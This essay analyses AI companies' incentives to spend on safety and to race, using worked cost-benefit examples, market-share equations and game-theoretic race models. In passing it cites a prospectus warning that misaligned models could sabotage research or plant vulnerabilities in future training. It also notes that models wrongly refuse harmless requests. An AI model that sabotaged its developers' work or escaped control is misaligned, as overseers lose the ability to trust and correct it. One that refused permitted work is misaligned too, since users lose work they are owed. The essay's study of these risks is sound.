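Even founders who cared as much about strangers as about themselves could take too much risk, because people who expect disaster tend not to start AI companies. For example, five honest, unselfish and equally well-informed people might put the probability of extinction at 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%, an average of 21%. If everyone whose estimate is above 20% refuses to build, the three who remain have an average estimate of 6%, about a quarter of the whole group's.

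Amodei's public estimate of 10% to 25% and Musk's of 10% to 20% are at or above the 5% or 10% that the median AI researcher gave. One likely reason is that people who expect AI to become extremely powerful are more inclined both to fear it and to want to build it. Among them, those who think they can personally make it safer have the most reason to start a company. The founders may therefore be unusually optimistic about how much they can reduce the risk, rather than about the risk itself.

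Something similar happens among employees. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports his warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superhuman AI, but stayed at the company.

Companies can also remove people who raise concerns. In October OpenAI defended firing safety researchers for an alleged breach of trust (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The researchers said the firings would make other safety staff afraid to speak up. If they are right, even executives whose concern is sincere may hear less about dangers at their company.

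## Whether careful developers can make up for indifferent buyers

A developer can protect third parties without waiting for its customers to ask. If it makes its models refuse dangerous requests, even customers who never think about catastrophe get the safer models. The developer then has to pay for the safety itself, from its profits or its investors' money, or give up some of its product's advantage over competitors.

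How much a developer spends on safety depends on how much of the harm from a catastrophe it takes into account and on what it loses by spending. Suppose for now that it only has to consider its buyers and isn't racing anyone to build a more powerful system first.

### When to stop spending

Under the decision rule, a developer should keep adding precautions until the last dollar spent on them costs as much as it is worth. For that last dollar,

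1 + *m* = *v* + *q* × *L* × [*s* + *a*(1 − *s*)]

- *m* is the profit the developer loses because the precaution makes customers leave or use the model less.
- *v* is what buyers will pay for the extra protection.
- The remaining term is the harm the developer counts, where *q* is how much the last dollar lowers the probability of catastrophe.

If the left side is smaller than the right, the developer should spend more. For third-party protection, *v* is close to zero, so spending more makes sense only if the harm the developer counts outweighs both the dollar spent and the lost sales.

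Suppose a developer sells $17 billion of AI services a quarter and keeps half of each extra dollar of sales after paying to run its models. It can tighten its safeguards in steps, each of which costs $50 million a quarter and makes the product 1% worse, which customers dislike as much as a 1% price rise. The first step lowers the probability of the survivable catastrophe that quarter by 0.1 percentage points, and each further step lowers it by half as much as the one before. The owners count only the $1.5 trillion they would lose themselves.

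| Step | Cut in probability (percentage points) | Worth to society | Worth to the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | $10 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2 | 0.05 | $5 billion | $750 million |
| 3 | 0.025 | $2.5 billion | $375 million |
| 4 | 0.0125 | $1.25 billion | $188 million |
| 5 | 0.0063 | $625 million | $94 million |
| 6 | 0.0031 | $313 million | $47 million |

If customers are loyal, each step might lose the developer 1% of its sales, which is $170 million of revenue and $85 million of profit. Each step would then cost $135 million in all, and the owners would approve four steps. If customers switch readily, each step might lose 10% of the original sales and cost $900 million in all, and the owners would approve only the first.

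Society would want at least six steps in either case. A sale lost to a competitor is a loss to the developer but not to society, so the social cost of a step is $50 million plus at most $170 million of inconvenience to customers. Even a developer that counted the full $10 trillion of harm would stop after the fourth step if its customers switched readily, because it would still lose $900 million on each step.

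These figures also overstate how much a developer's safeguards reduce risk when its customers switch, because they are based on the assumption that the safeguards work equally well however many people leave. Someone who wants help designing a virus would probably be among the first to leave, and a less careful competitor might provide that help.

Real customers seem to be somewhere between the two cases. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. It estimates that in the short run a 1% price rise lowers usage by slightly more than 1%, which is close to the loyal case, and it finds that most firms concentrate their use on a single model. But *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) finds that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once, so they can easily move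 work between them. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (fragments of text) processed through OpenRouter, describes hobbyists and automated pipelines as very sensitive to cost, and many other users as willing to pay more for quality or stability.

A founder's fear of death could justify more steps than the owners' financial interests do. If the steps lowered the probability of extinction by the same amounts, a founder with a 1.3% stake who values their own life at $100 billion would want the company to spend up to $7.7 billion on the first step and just under $1 billion on the fourth. This founder would approve four steps even if customers switched readily. Taking them would lose the company 40% of its sales and $3.6 billion a quarter, and it would need a way to cover these losses.

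### Where the money could come from

Anthropic's accounts give some idea of what a leading developer can afford. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) put the company's profit at about $2.5 billion, excluding stock-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. That profit would cover the first two steps with customers who switch readily, but not a third. It is a generous measure, because stock-based pay costs shareholders money when new shares dilute their own.

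The profit could grow as computing becomes cheaper. Anthropic underestimated demand and had to buy computing at short notice, which led to a $5 billion charge in that quarter. It expects to replace that computing with cheaper long-term capacity. While computing is scarce, though, safety testing is also expensive, because chips that run tests can't serve customers.

Developers could also raise prices to pay for safety. If usage falls by 1.1% for each 1% rise in price, the developer in the example could raise its prices by 5% and lose only about $80 million of revenue. It would save about $440 million in running costs because customers would use its models less, leaving $360 million a quarter for safety. Anthropic instead lowered its prices. Nolan reports that cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The company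 presumably expects customers to react more strongly to prices over a year than the short-run estimate of 1.1% suggests.

By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors by October and used about $10 billion of it. With roughly $250 billion after the share sale, the company could pay its expenses at the third-quarter rate for more than three years without any revenue.

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) suggests that before approving a launch, boards should have their finance chief model whether a 90-day delay would cause a financial crisis. If such a delay held Anthropic's revenue at $17 billion for a quarter in which it would otherwise have grown by 47% again, the company would forgo about $8 billion of revenue, which it could easily afford.

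However, Anthropic is less able to give up sales than its cash suggests, because it can meet its roughly $900 billion of spending commitments only if its revenue keeps growing fast. Its value also depends on future sales. In the example, losing 10% of sales for a quarter costs $850 million in profit, but if those customers never came back, the owners of a $1.5 trillion company could lose $150 billion. So a developer can afford a precaution much more easily if the customers who leave because of it are likely to return.

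A technical lead also helps to pay for safety. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) analyzes a platform that sends work to the cheapest provider whose model does it well enough. The winner's margin settles at the difference between its own cost and that of the next-cheapest qualified provider. If a job costs one developer $6 and the next $10, the first can spend almost $4 on safety and still get the work. If it spends slightly more than $4, or if a safeguard pushes its model below the required quality, it loses all the work. Margins in the paper range from 10% to 71%, depending on the task and the quality required, so a developer could afford the same safeguard for some uses but not others.

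Such leads tend not to last. Demirer and colleagues found frequent turnover among the leading models. In late October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon outperformed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks, according to Deutscher. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth to a period when its models compared less well with competitors'. If he is right, customers notice a drop in relative quality within months.

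### Protection that buyers don't notice

Some precautions leave the product unchanged. For these, *m* is zero and it doesn't matter how readily customers switch. If the steps in the example didn't make the product worse, each would cost only $50 million, and the owners would approve five steps with either kind of customer.

Developers can accept outside inspection without making their product worse for customers. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He was willing to do this alone, but wanted the industry to coordinate on slowing the growth of AI's capabilities. A slowdown gives customers a worse product than they would otherwise have had. Better security against model theft is more like inspection, since customers rarely notice it.

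Other precautions affect customers only later. Deutscher reports that Anthropic is considering whether to require people to review and approve some research tasks that its models now do automatically. This would not change today's product, but it would slow research and might delay the next model.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Fradkin found that usage of a new model rises quickly and then stabilizes within weeks, so a developer that releases late may miss the period when many customers decide what to use. But apps that use several models can switch back to that developer as easily as they switched away.

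Developers can also make a safeguard less annoying. Suppose better engineering lets each step in the example make the product only 0.1% worse instead of 1%, perhaps because the model wrongly refuses far fewer harmless requests. With customers who switch readily, the cost of a step would fall from $900 million to $135 million, and the owners would approve four steps instead of one, even if they cared no more about strangers than before.

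This trade-off between safety and performance also affects whether governments should subsidize weaker developers. In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), subsidies that help them catch up are a bad idea if making AI safer greatly reduces its performance, because developers with similar abilities then neglect safety to get ahead. The paper describes this as the more likely case.

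### What happens to market share

A developer can afford to be careful today and still lose ground every year. Suppose the market contains careful and careless developers, and the careful ones have a share *x* of sales. Safety costs reduce their growth by *t* per quarter, while trust, recruitment and reliability add *b*. Their share then changes according to

d*x*/dτ = *x*(1 − *x*)(*b* − *t*)

where τ is time in quarters. This is the same as saying that the ratio of careful to careless sales grows or shrinks at the constant rate *b* − *t*. If *t* exceeds *b* by 5% a quarter, the ratio falls to 37% of its starting value in five years, so careful developers who began with half the market have about 27% left.

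| *b* − *t*, per quarter | Share after one year, starting from 50% | Share after five years |
|---|---|---|
| +5% | 55% | 73% |
| −1% | 49% | 45% |
| −5% | 45% | 27% |
| −20% | 31% | 2% |

The developers' concern for other people doesn't appear in this equation. A founder who cares a great deal will put up with losing customers for longer than one who cares less, but if both take the same precautions, they will lose customers equally fast. If the founder gives up, the company becomes careless and careful developers' share drops at once. To keep its share indefinitely, a careful developer has to limit itself to precautions that add at least as much growth as they take away.

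A gradual loss of market share might be acceptable if the danger is near. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two for alignment research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. At 5% a quarter, careful developers would go from 50% of the market to 40% in two years. That loss would be worth accepting to avoid a catastrophe, provided that the careless developers didn't cause one in the meantime.

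Nobody seems to have measured *b* − *t* for AI developers, and it would be hard to do because their growth varies so much. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, a change far larger than a difference of five percentage points. A company could also lose market share for years while its sales grew rapidly. Both *b* and *t* can change too. The growth lost to safety probably rises when competitors have equally good models, because customers can then switch.

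### The case that safety sells

Amodei has long argued that a company can build carefully and succeed commercially. In his November essay, he says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. If so, the company has still grown, with third-quarter revenue about twelve times that of a year earlier. This is weak evidence on *b*, though, because Anthropic also had very good models, and it might have grown even faster without the sacrifices.

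Recruitment may be the strongest part of the argument. Nottingham suggests in *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?* that fewer than 100 people have the skill to lead the research needed for superintelligence, and that many of them won't simply go to the company that pays most. The number is a blogger's guess, but if it is roughly right, a reputation for safety that attracted even a few of them could be worth more than the sales a developer loses by making its model cautious.

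Customers also reward some kinds of trustworthiness. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models cost 90% less than comparable closed ones. Yet *State of AI* reports heavy use of expensive closed models, and suggests that people will pay for a model that is clearly better or that they trust more. Much of that trust probably concerns whether the model will do the customer's own work properly. A company that publicly takes a stand for people who aren't its customers can lose customers as well as win them, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

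Developers increasingly depend on their own models too. Anthropic told investors that its models write much of its code and do a growing part of its research, including safety research. The risk factors in its prospectus, quoted in an article by Nolan, include a warning that misaligned models could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. Such a company has a commercial reason to make its models trustworthy even if no outside buyer would pay for it. That reason applies much more to preventing sabotage and loss of control than to stopping a customer who wants to make a virus.

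Amodei expects competitors to copy practices that attract recruits, and sometimes customers. If they do, the careful company loses its advantage, but its competitors take on the same burden. Careful developers' share of the market can then rise without any customers switching, because careless developers have changed their behavior. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Companies are also most likely to copy the practices that recruits and customers can see. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on how well these work in the long term.

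Investing in safety can even increase some kinds of harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies whose products sometimes injure their customers. Safety investment can prevent only some of these accidents. It also lowers a company's accident costs, so the company sells more, and the accidents it can't prevent happen more often. Total harm may rise or fall, depending on how the costs vary.

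### Whether only profit-maximizers stay at the frontier

Some critics think that *b* hardly matters because investors will never allow a large *t*. Training the most capable models is so expensive that only giant technology companies and large investors can fund it, and they have little reason to spend billions on a model that its developer might decline to release. A developer that wants their money must therefore act like any other profit-maximizing company, whatever its founders believe, or fall behind.

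OpenAI's firing of Altman in November 2023 is a good example for these critics. After the nonprofit board fired him, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and any staff who followed, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to take him back. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause also fits their argument. One executive said it made no sense to commit alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators.

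The prospectus provides further support. Mowshowitz interprets it to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself. Amodei has warned that this process could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control AI. If Mowshowitz's reading is correct, the company thinks it can't compete without one of the things its chief executive fears most.

Anthropic's legal form gives it some room to resist commercial pressure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of other people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Nottingham calls such companies "mission-constrained profit-maximizers" at most. The law lets directors accept a lower profit for the sake of other people, but it doesn't provide the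 money to do so or bring back customers who leave.

Even so, the claim that only profit-maximizers survive is too strong. Anthropic took a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, about 12% of its revenue that quarter, though no customer had asked it to. The charge was non-cash and the program may help with recruitment, but shareholders bore the cost. The same amount would pay for the first two safety steps in the example, even if customers switch readily. Anthropic also delayed its next models by six weeks without any agreement from its competitors.

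If careful companies lose ground at 5% a quarter, a developer can keep making sacrifices of this size for years. At 20% a quarter it could not do so for long, because its share would fall from half the market to 2% in five years. The critics are most likely to be right about precautions that make a model noticeably worse or later than a competitor's, quarter after quarter. A developer that cares about catastrophe risk can keep up those precautions only until its lead or its investors' patience runs out.

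## Why a shared catastrophe may fail to slow a race

However much a developer could lose in a catastrophe, it may see little reason to slow down if a rival is about to deploy the same kind of system. Holding back might then change who causes the catastrophe without making it less likely, and founders who fear extinction would die whichever company caused it.

Racing means developing faster than one would choose if every rival had to keep the same pace. Economists and philosophers have built several models of racing, which differ on whether the size of the catastrophe affects a racing developer's choices at all, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about what the rival will do.

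### Teams that cut corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

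Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team gets 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 0 nobody minds who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Consider a team that doesn't know how capable anyone is, itself included, and lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of finishing first rises by ε/μ. Taking first place from a rival is worth *se*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − *e*. But the team's own AI is now more dangerous by ε, which matters in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so the teams settle on

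*s* = μ / (*en*)

or on complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

The probability of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five when μ = 1 and enmity is maximal. If enmity is only one half, two teams take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues also found that information usually makes the race more dangerous. If the two hostile teams know how capable they both are, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because the stronger team takes only the precautions its lead allows.

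As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, a disaster in this model affects every team equally. A team therefore can't protect itself by dropping out.

### How the cost of catastrophe drops out

That assumption has large consequences in a recent model of a race between two developers, which *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends to more than two. The developer that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower.

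- *V* is what a working system is worth.
- *S* is the follower's share of that value.
- π is the probability that the system works as intended.
- *D* is what each developer loses in the catastrophe that follows if it doesn't.
- *I* is what the leader pays to deploy.

The leader's average payoff is

(1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

and the follower's is

*S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The follower deployed nothing but suffers the same catastrophe, so the term (1 − π)*D* is in both payoffs. It disappears when one subtracts the follower's payoff from the leader's, which leaves (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*. Leading is better than following whenever this is positive, so a developer that expects its rival to deploy will try to get in first once *V* exceeds the preemption threshold,

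*V*ₚ = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

A developer that compared deploying with nobody deploying would need the leader's payoff to be above zero. That gives the survival threshold,

*V*ₛ = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π)

*D* matters a lot here. The table uses *I* = 1, *S* = 0 and π = 0.5. Its last column shows the value needed to justify deployment if one counts both developers' losses.

| Cost of catastrophe, *D* | *V*ₚ | *V*ₛ | Gap, *V*ₛ − *V*ₚ | Value needed, counting both developers |
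|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| 100 | 2 | 102 | 100 | 202 |

Economists call the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where a developer deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. At *D* = 100 and *V* = 50, for example, the leader loses 26 on average and the follower loses 50, while neither would lose anything if nobody deployed. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* notes that if the winner takes everything, this region exists for any catastrophe with an expected loss above zero.

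The probability of catastrophe has some effect on the preemption threshold, but the severity has none. A developer whose system fails wins no prize, so if π falls from 0.9 to 0.5, *V*ₚ rises from 1.1 to 2.

*D* can include anything a developer would lose no matter who deployed the system. That covers the founders' own lives and, to whatever extent the founders care about them, the lives of 8 billion strangers. In this model, founders who cared about strangers as much as about themselves would therefore race as early as founders who didn't care about them at all, even though concern for others can be by far the largest part of a founder's stake in preventing extinction.

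Losses that fall only on the developer responsible don't cancel. If causing the catastrophe cost the leader an additional 10 in damages or ruined shares, *V*ₚ would rise from 2 to 12. Part of the $1.5 trillion that Anthropic's owners could lose falls in this category, because Anthropic might survive a catastrophe that a competitor caused. Fear of bankruptcy could therefore slow a developer in a race even when fear of death doesn't. This applies only to catastrophes that humanity survives, because every developer would lose everything in an extinction.

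### Trusting yourself more than your rivals

The cancellation also requires both developers to be equally likely to build a safe system, and founders often think that they are the more careful ones. Suppose a developer gives itself a probability π_self of success and its rival a lower one, π_rival. If the winner takes everything, leading is better than following by

π_self × *V* − *I* + *D*(π_self − π_rival)

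The last term, the "saviour premium", is the harm that the developer expects to prevent by deploying in its rival's place. It grows with *D*, so a worse catastrophe makes the developer deploy sooner.

With *I* = 1 and probabilities of 50% and 45%, the preemption threshold is 1 when *D* = 10 and −8 when *D* = 100. At −8, the developer would want to deploy first even if its system were commercially worthless.

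The premium on arriving first is largest for the founders who care most about other people. A founder who values each stranger's life at $1,000 counts extinction as an $8 trillion loss. If this founder thinks the rival is one percentage point more likely than they are to cause it, arriving first is worth $80 billion for that reason alone. With the same difference in risk, the premium is only $1 billion for a founder who cares only about their own life, even if they value it at $100 billion.

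A founder who believes the world is safer with their company in front may be right, provided that the rival would otherwise deploy at the same time. But two rivals can each believe this about their own company, and at most one of them is right.

A careful developer can also lose its safety advantage by hurrying. In the two-developer model, the probability of success is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how quickly that research makes success more likely. If two years of research give the careful developer a 50% chance of success, 18 months give it only 41%. If it deployed six months early to beat a rival with a 45% chance, it would make catastrophe more likely than if it let the rival go first.

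The same algebra implies that a smaller disaster wouldn't slow the race. It might convince developers that *D* is larger than they had thought, but a larger *D* either leaves the preemption threshold unchanged or, if they distrust each other, lowers it. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't fit this prediction well, since OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back in the following months. The companies may have learned that their own systems were less reliable than they had assumed, which would reduce π_self, or become more hopeful that their rivals would slow down too.

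### When every developer adds to the danger

In the two-developer race, a developer that stays out makes nobody safer. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes instead that each developer's research creates its own danger, so one developer can lower the total danger by slowing down. The catastrophe is a loss of control, or a similar failure, that wipes out every developer's value, whether it causes extinction or a very large harm that humanity survives.

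Three developers go through a period of rapid progress, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. If the developers go more slowly, safety research has more time to accumulate before the most dangerous models arrive. At full speed, with half of their computing power spent on capability research, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan took both figures from a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, where they are judgments rather than measurements.

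Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, *H*, which corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−*H*). With *N* developers, each one's research carries 1/*N* of the total, so a month's delay by one developer saves 1/*N* of what a month's delay by all of them would save. The delay has two costs for that developer. It postpones profits, at a monthly discount rate *r*. It also reduces the developer's chance of winning the prize of commercial leadership, which costs it κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Here κ is how much the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the whole industry's value instead of a probability of success. Multiplying both costs by *N* gives the hurdle,

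*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

This is how much hazard a month's delay by everyone would have to save before any one developer accepted its own part of the delay. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, it comes to about 8.3% a month:

- 0.25% is ordinary discounting.
- 0.50% comes from hazard that each developer ignores, because two-thirds of the loss it risks falls on the other two.
- 7.5% comes from the contest for the prize.

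Under a common rule that sets one pace for all three developers, only the 0.25% remains. Nobody's odds of winning change if everyone waits, and the industry as a whole counts the losses of all its members. If the risk starts at 75%, a month's delay by all three would have to lower it to about 73% before a racing developer accepted its part, but only to 74.94% under the common rule.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
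|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each developer counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates. Gan doesn't expect the White House accord of September 2026 to slow the race, because it covers safety audits but not speed, so each developer would gain as much from hurrying as before.

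Replacing the race with a common rule lowers the risk of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. The share of that drop due to the contest depends on the order of the changes. Ending the contest first lowers the risk to 12%, which accounts for 91% of the drop. If developers first start counting all the hazard they add, the risk falls to 33%, and ending the contest then removes the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the drop.

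The order matters because each force strengthens the other. Developers that count a third of the hazard they create will accept three times as much of it for the same gain in speed. If they counted all of it, the contest would add 2.5% to the hurdle instead of 7.5%. There is no single correct order, and the average of the two is 65%.

Even the common rule maximizes only the combined value of the three developers. Gan leaves out harm to anyone else and any benefit to customers, so the rule isn't meant to protect the public. If the catastrophe is extinction, the remaining 6% risk amounts to about 480 million expected deaths.

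Founders who cared about people outside the industry would slow down in this race, because their speed adds to the danger. Gan doesn't include such founders, but we can add them by dividing the hurdle by the ratio of all the harm a founder counts to the founder's own financial loss. A ratio of 33 would lower the racing hurdle to the common rule's level. For a founder with $20 billion in shares, that means counting $660 billion of harm, or about $80 for each human life. If all three developers had founders like this, they would go as slowly as the common rule requires, even without an agreement.

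That is a very low price for a life, so founders who race probably think that the risk is far below 75% or that their own speed adds little to it.

### More developers, more speed

In Gan's model, adding developers speeds up the race. If each developer's computing power stays the same, two developers each use 11% of theirs on capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 53%. With four developers, the share rises to 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk to 81%. In reality there are more than four developers, and they still use much of their computing power to serve customers. Gan leaves the monthly revenue from those customers out of the developers' calculations.

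*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and AGI, if achieved, is more likely to lead to catastrophe. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected payoff.

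Armstrong and colleagues' formula roughly shows how such a cutoff can arise. On their scale, a disaster is worth 0 and success is worth 1. Suppose each team values a world without the AI at 0.3, and μ and *e* are both 1. Three teams settle on a safety level of 0.33, so winning is on average slightly better than a world without the AI. Four teams settle on 0.25, so even the winner would on average have been better off if nobody had built it.

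A firm gains nothing by quitting such a race on its own. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda says that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Her co-author Ethan Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because shared limits ease the pressure to keep up with rivals.

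Giving every firm more money and computing power always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on risk also depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the cutoff. With fewer firms than the cutoff, more resources can make AGI safer because each firm can put more into both speed and precautions, so a limit on computing power might backfire. Extra resources make AGI more dangerous when the number of firms is above the cutoff.

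Reducing the number of rivals is different from having them share their work. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* considers developers that pool data, computing power and designs. Pooling lets them finish sooner, which leaves less time for safety research, so the expected damage rises unless they have to pay a fee that reflects that damage.

### Whether the rival will really go ahead

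In the two-developer race, the harm from a catastrophe cancels out of each developer's decision because each is certain that the other will deploy. If a developer has any doubt about this, the harm affects its decision.

Let *t* be the probability that if one developer holds back for good, its rival will too. If the winner takes everything, holding back is the better choice when

*t* > (π*V* − *I*) / ((1 − π)*D*)

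A larger *D* lowers the right-hand side, so the developer needs less trust in its rival to hold back. In the earlier example with *V* = 50 and *D* = 100, the developer should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 48% chance that its rival will do the same. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, a chance above 4.8% would be enough.

A founder with even a little concern for strangers can have reason to hold back despite having very little trust that a rival will do the same. For example, a founder who expects to gain $20 billion from success, sees a 10% risk of extinction and values each stranger's life at $1,000 should hold back if there is more than about a 2% chance that the rival will too. This calculation ignores any good that AI might do for other people. Given the same gain and risk, a selfish founder who valued their own life at $100 billion would go ahead even if the rival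 were certain to wait.

Trusting rivals to hold back is harder to justify when there are several of them. If there are five, and each independently has a 50% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is about 3%.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion through game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does. But in an AI race, if the other side holds back, going ahead makes sense only when the risk of catastrophe is below *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the gain from winning and *D* is the loss from catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that limit is 10%. Above that limit, the race becomes a stag hunt, in which both sides prefer to hold back together, but each will go ahead if it expects the other to.

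The two-developer model is a stag hunt over the same range as the suicide region, between *V*ₚ and *V*ₛ. In that range, a developer will wait if it expects its rival to wait, but will race at a loss if it expects its rival to deploy. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which developers might race disastrously, but a mutual pause would also hold throughout that range if each could trust the other to keep it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a high enough risk even rules out perpetual racing.

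The blog post quotes an opponent, Hunter Ash, who argues that deterrence works for nuclear weapons because the victim can strike back, whereas a country or company that stopped developing AI could do nothing if its rival secretly continued and succeeded. The post correctly replies that the fear of losing doesn't affect the 10% limit, but that fear does affect how much trust a pause needs. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, the required chance that the rival will hold back rises from 48% to 65% in the example above. Ash's objection is therefore mainly a reason to want good ways of checking what rivals are doing.

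The rival's decision to race may also depend on the developer's. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a developer that speeds up because it distrusts its rivals may cause the racing it feared.

Holding back can help even when the rival is sure to deploy eventually. If the rival is a year behind and spends that year on safety research, the chance of success rises from 50% to 65% under the learning curve used earlier. At *D* = 100, that raises the preemption threshold from 2 to 31. In Gan's race, if one developer alone cuts its research to the level set by the common rule, the total risk falls from 75% to 57%, partly because its rivals slow down somewhat in response. That is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

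The cancellation applies fully only to a developer whose rival is just as far along, just as careful and certain to go ahead. The leading developers are often nearly level, but it is much harder to know whether a rival is certain to go ahead.

### How much the winner takes

Developers have less reason to arrive first if the follower also gets a share of the value. With *I* = 1 and π = 0.5, the preemption threshold is 2 when the follower gets nothing, 4 when it gets a quarter of the value, and 20 when it gets 45%. If the leader and follower split the value equally, neither has a reason to pay to go first.

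However, a moderate share isn't enough to prevent a race at a loss. At *D* = 10, the suicide region disappears only if the follower gets at least 45% of the value, and at *D* = 100 this threshold rises to 49.5%.

Today's AI market doesn't look like a contest with a single winner. Customers use several models, leads last for months at most, and ChatGPT has lost much of its market share without collapsing. This could change if AI systems take over AI research, because a developer with slightly better models might then improve them faster than anyone else. The research organization RAND has published a framework for working out when economic feedback turns a temporary lead into a lasting limit on what rivals can do. RAND warns that people could overreact to a brief lead or underestimate a lasting one.

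Gan's contest is much less extreme than a winner-takes-all contest. Each month's head start improves a developer's odds against a rival by about 8%. With a year's lead over two equal rivals, a developer wins 55% of the time instead of 33%. Winning makes it four times as valuable as each loser, but the losers survive.

Even this mild contest has a strong effect, which depends heavily on how much a head start helps. If it helped only half as much, developers would put 8% of their computing power into capability research instead of 50%, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. Nobody has measured how much a month's lead is worth, so developers have to guess. A developer that wrongly expects the winner to take everything will race just as hard as if it were right. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that developers may be overestimating what victory would bring.

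### A contest fitted to the speed it explains

Gan's scenario assumes that racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability research. Gan set κ, the strength of the contest, to the value that would make them choose that amount, rather than estimating it from what developers do. At the resulting speed, a month's delay would avoid about 8.3% of the hazard. Discounting and ignored hazard account for 0.75%, and the contest has to account for the rest.

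The 7.5% is therefore a remainder, so it would include the effect of any other reason developers have to hurry. For instance, investors might be more impatient than Gan assumes. If developers discounted future profits by 1% a month instead of 0.25%, discounting and ignored hazard would account for 3%, leaving 5.3% for rivalry. Founders who hoped that AI would cure their diseases, or who underestimated the danger, would also go faster than discounting and ignored hazard can explain, and the 7.5% attributed to rivalry would include that extra speed.

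The contest also looks less important if the danger is lower. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% risk at full speed. The hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, and the contest explains 69% or 20% of the difference between racing and the common rule, depending on the order. The average is 44%, so ignored hazard explains more of the difference than the contest does.

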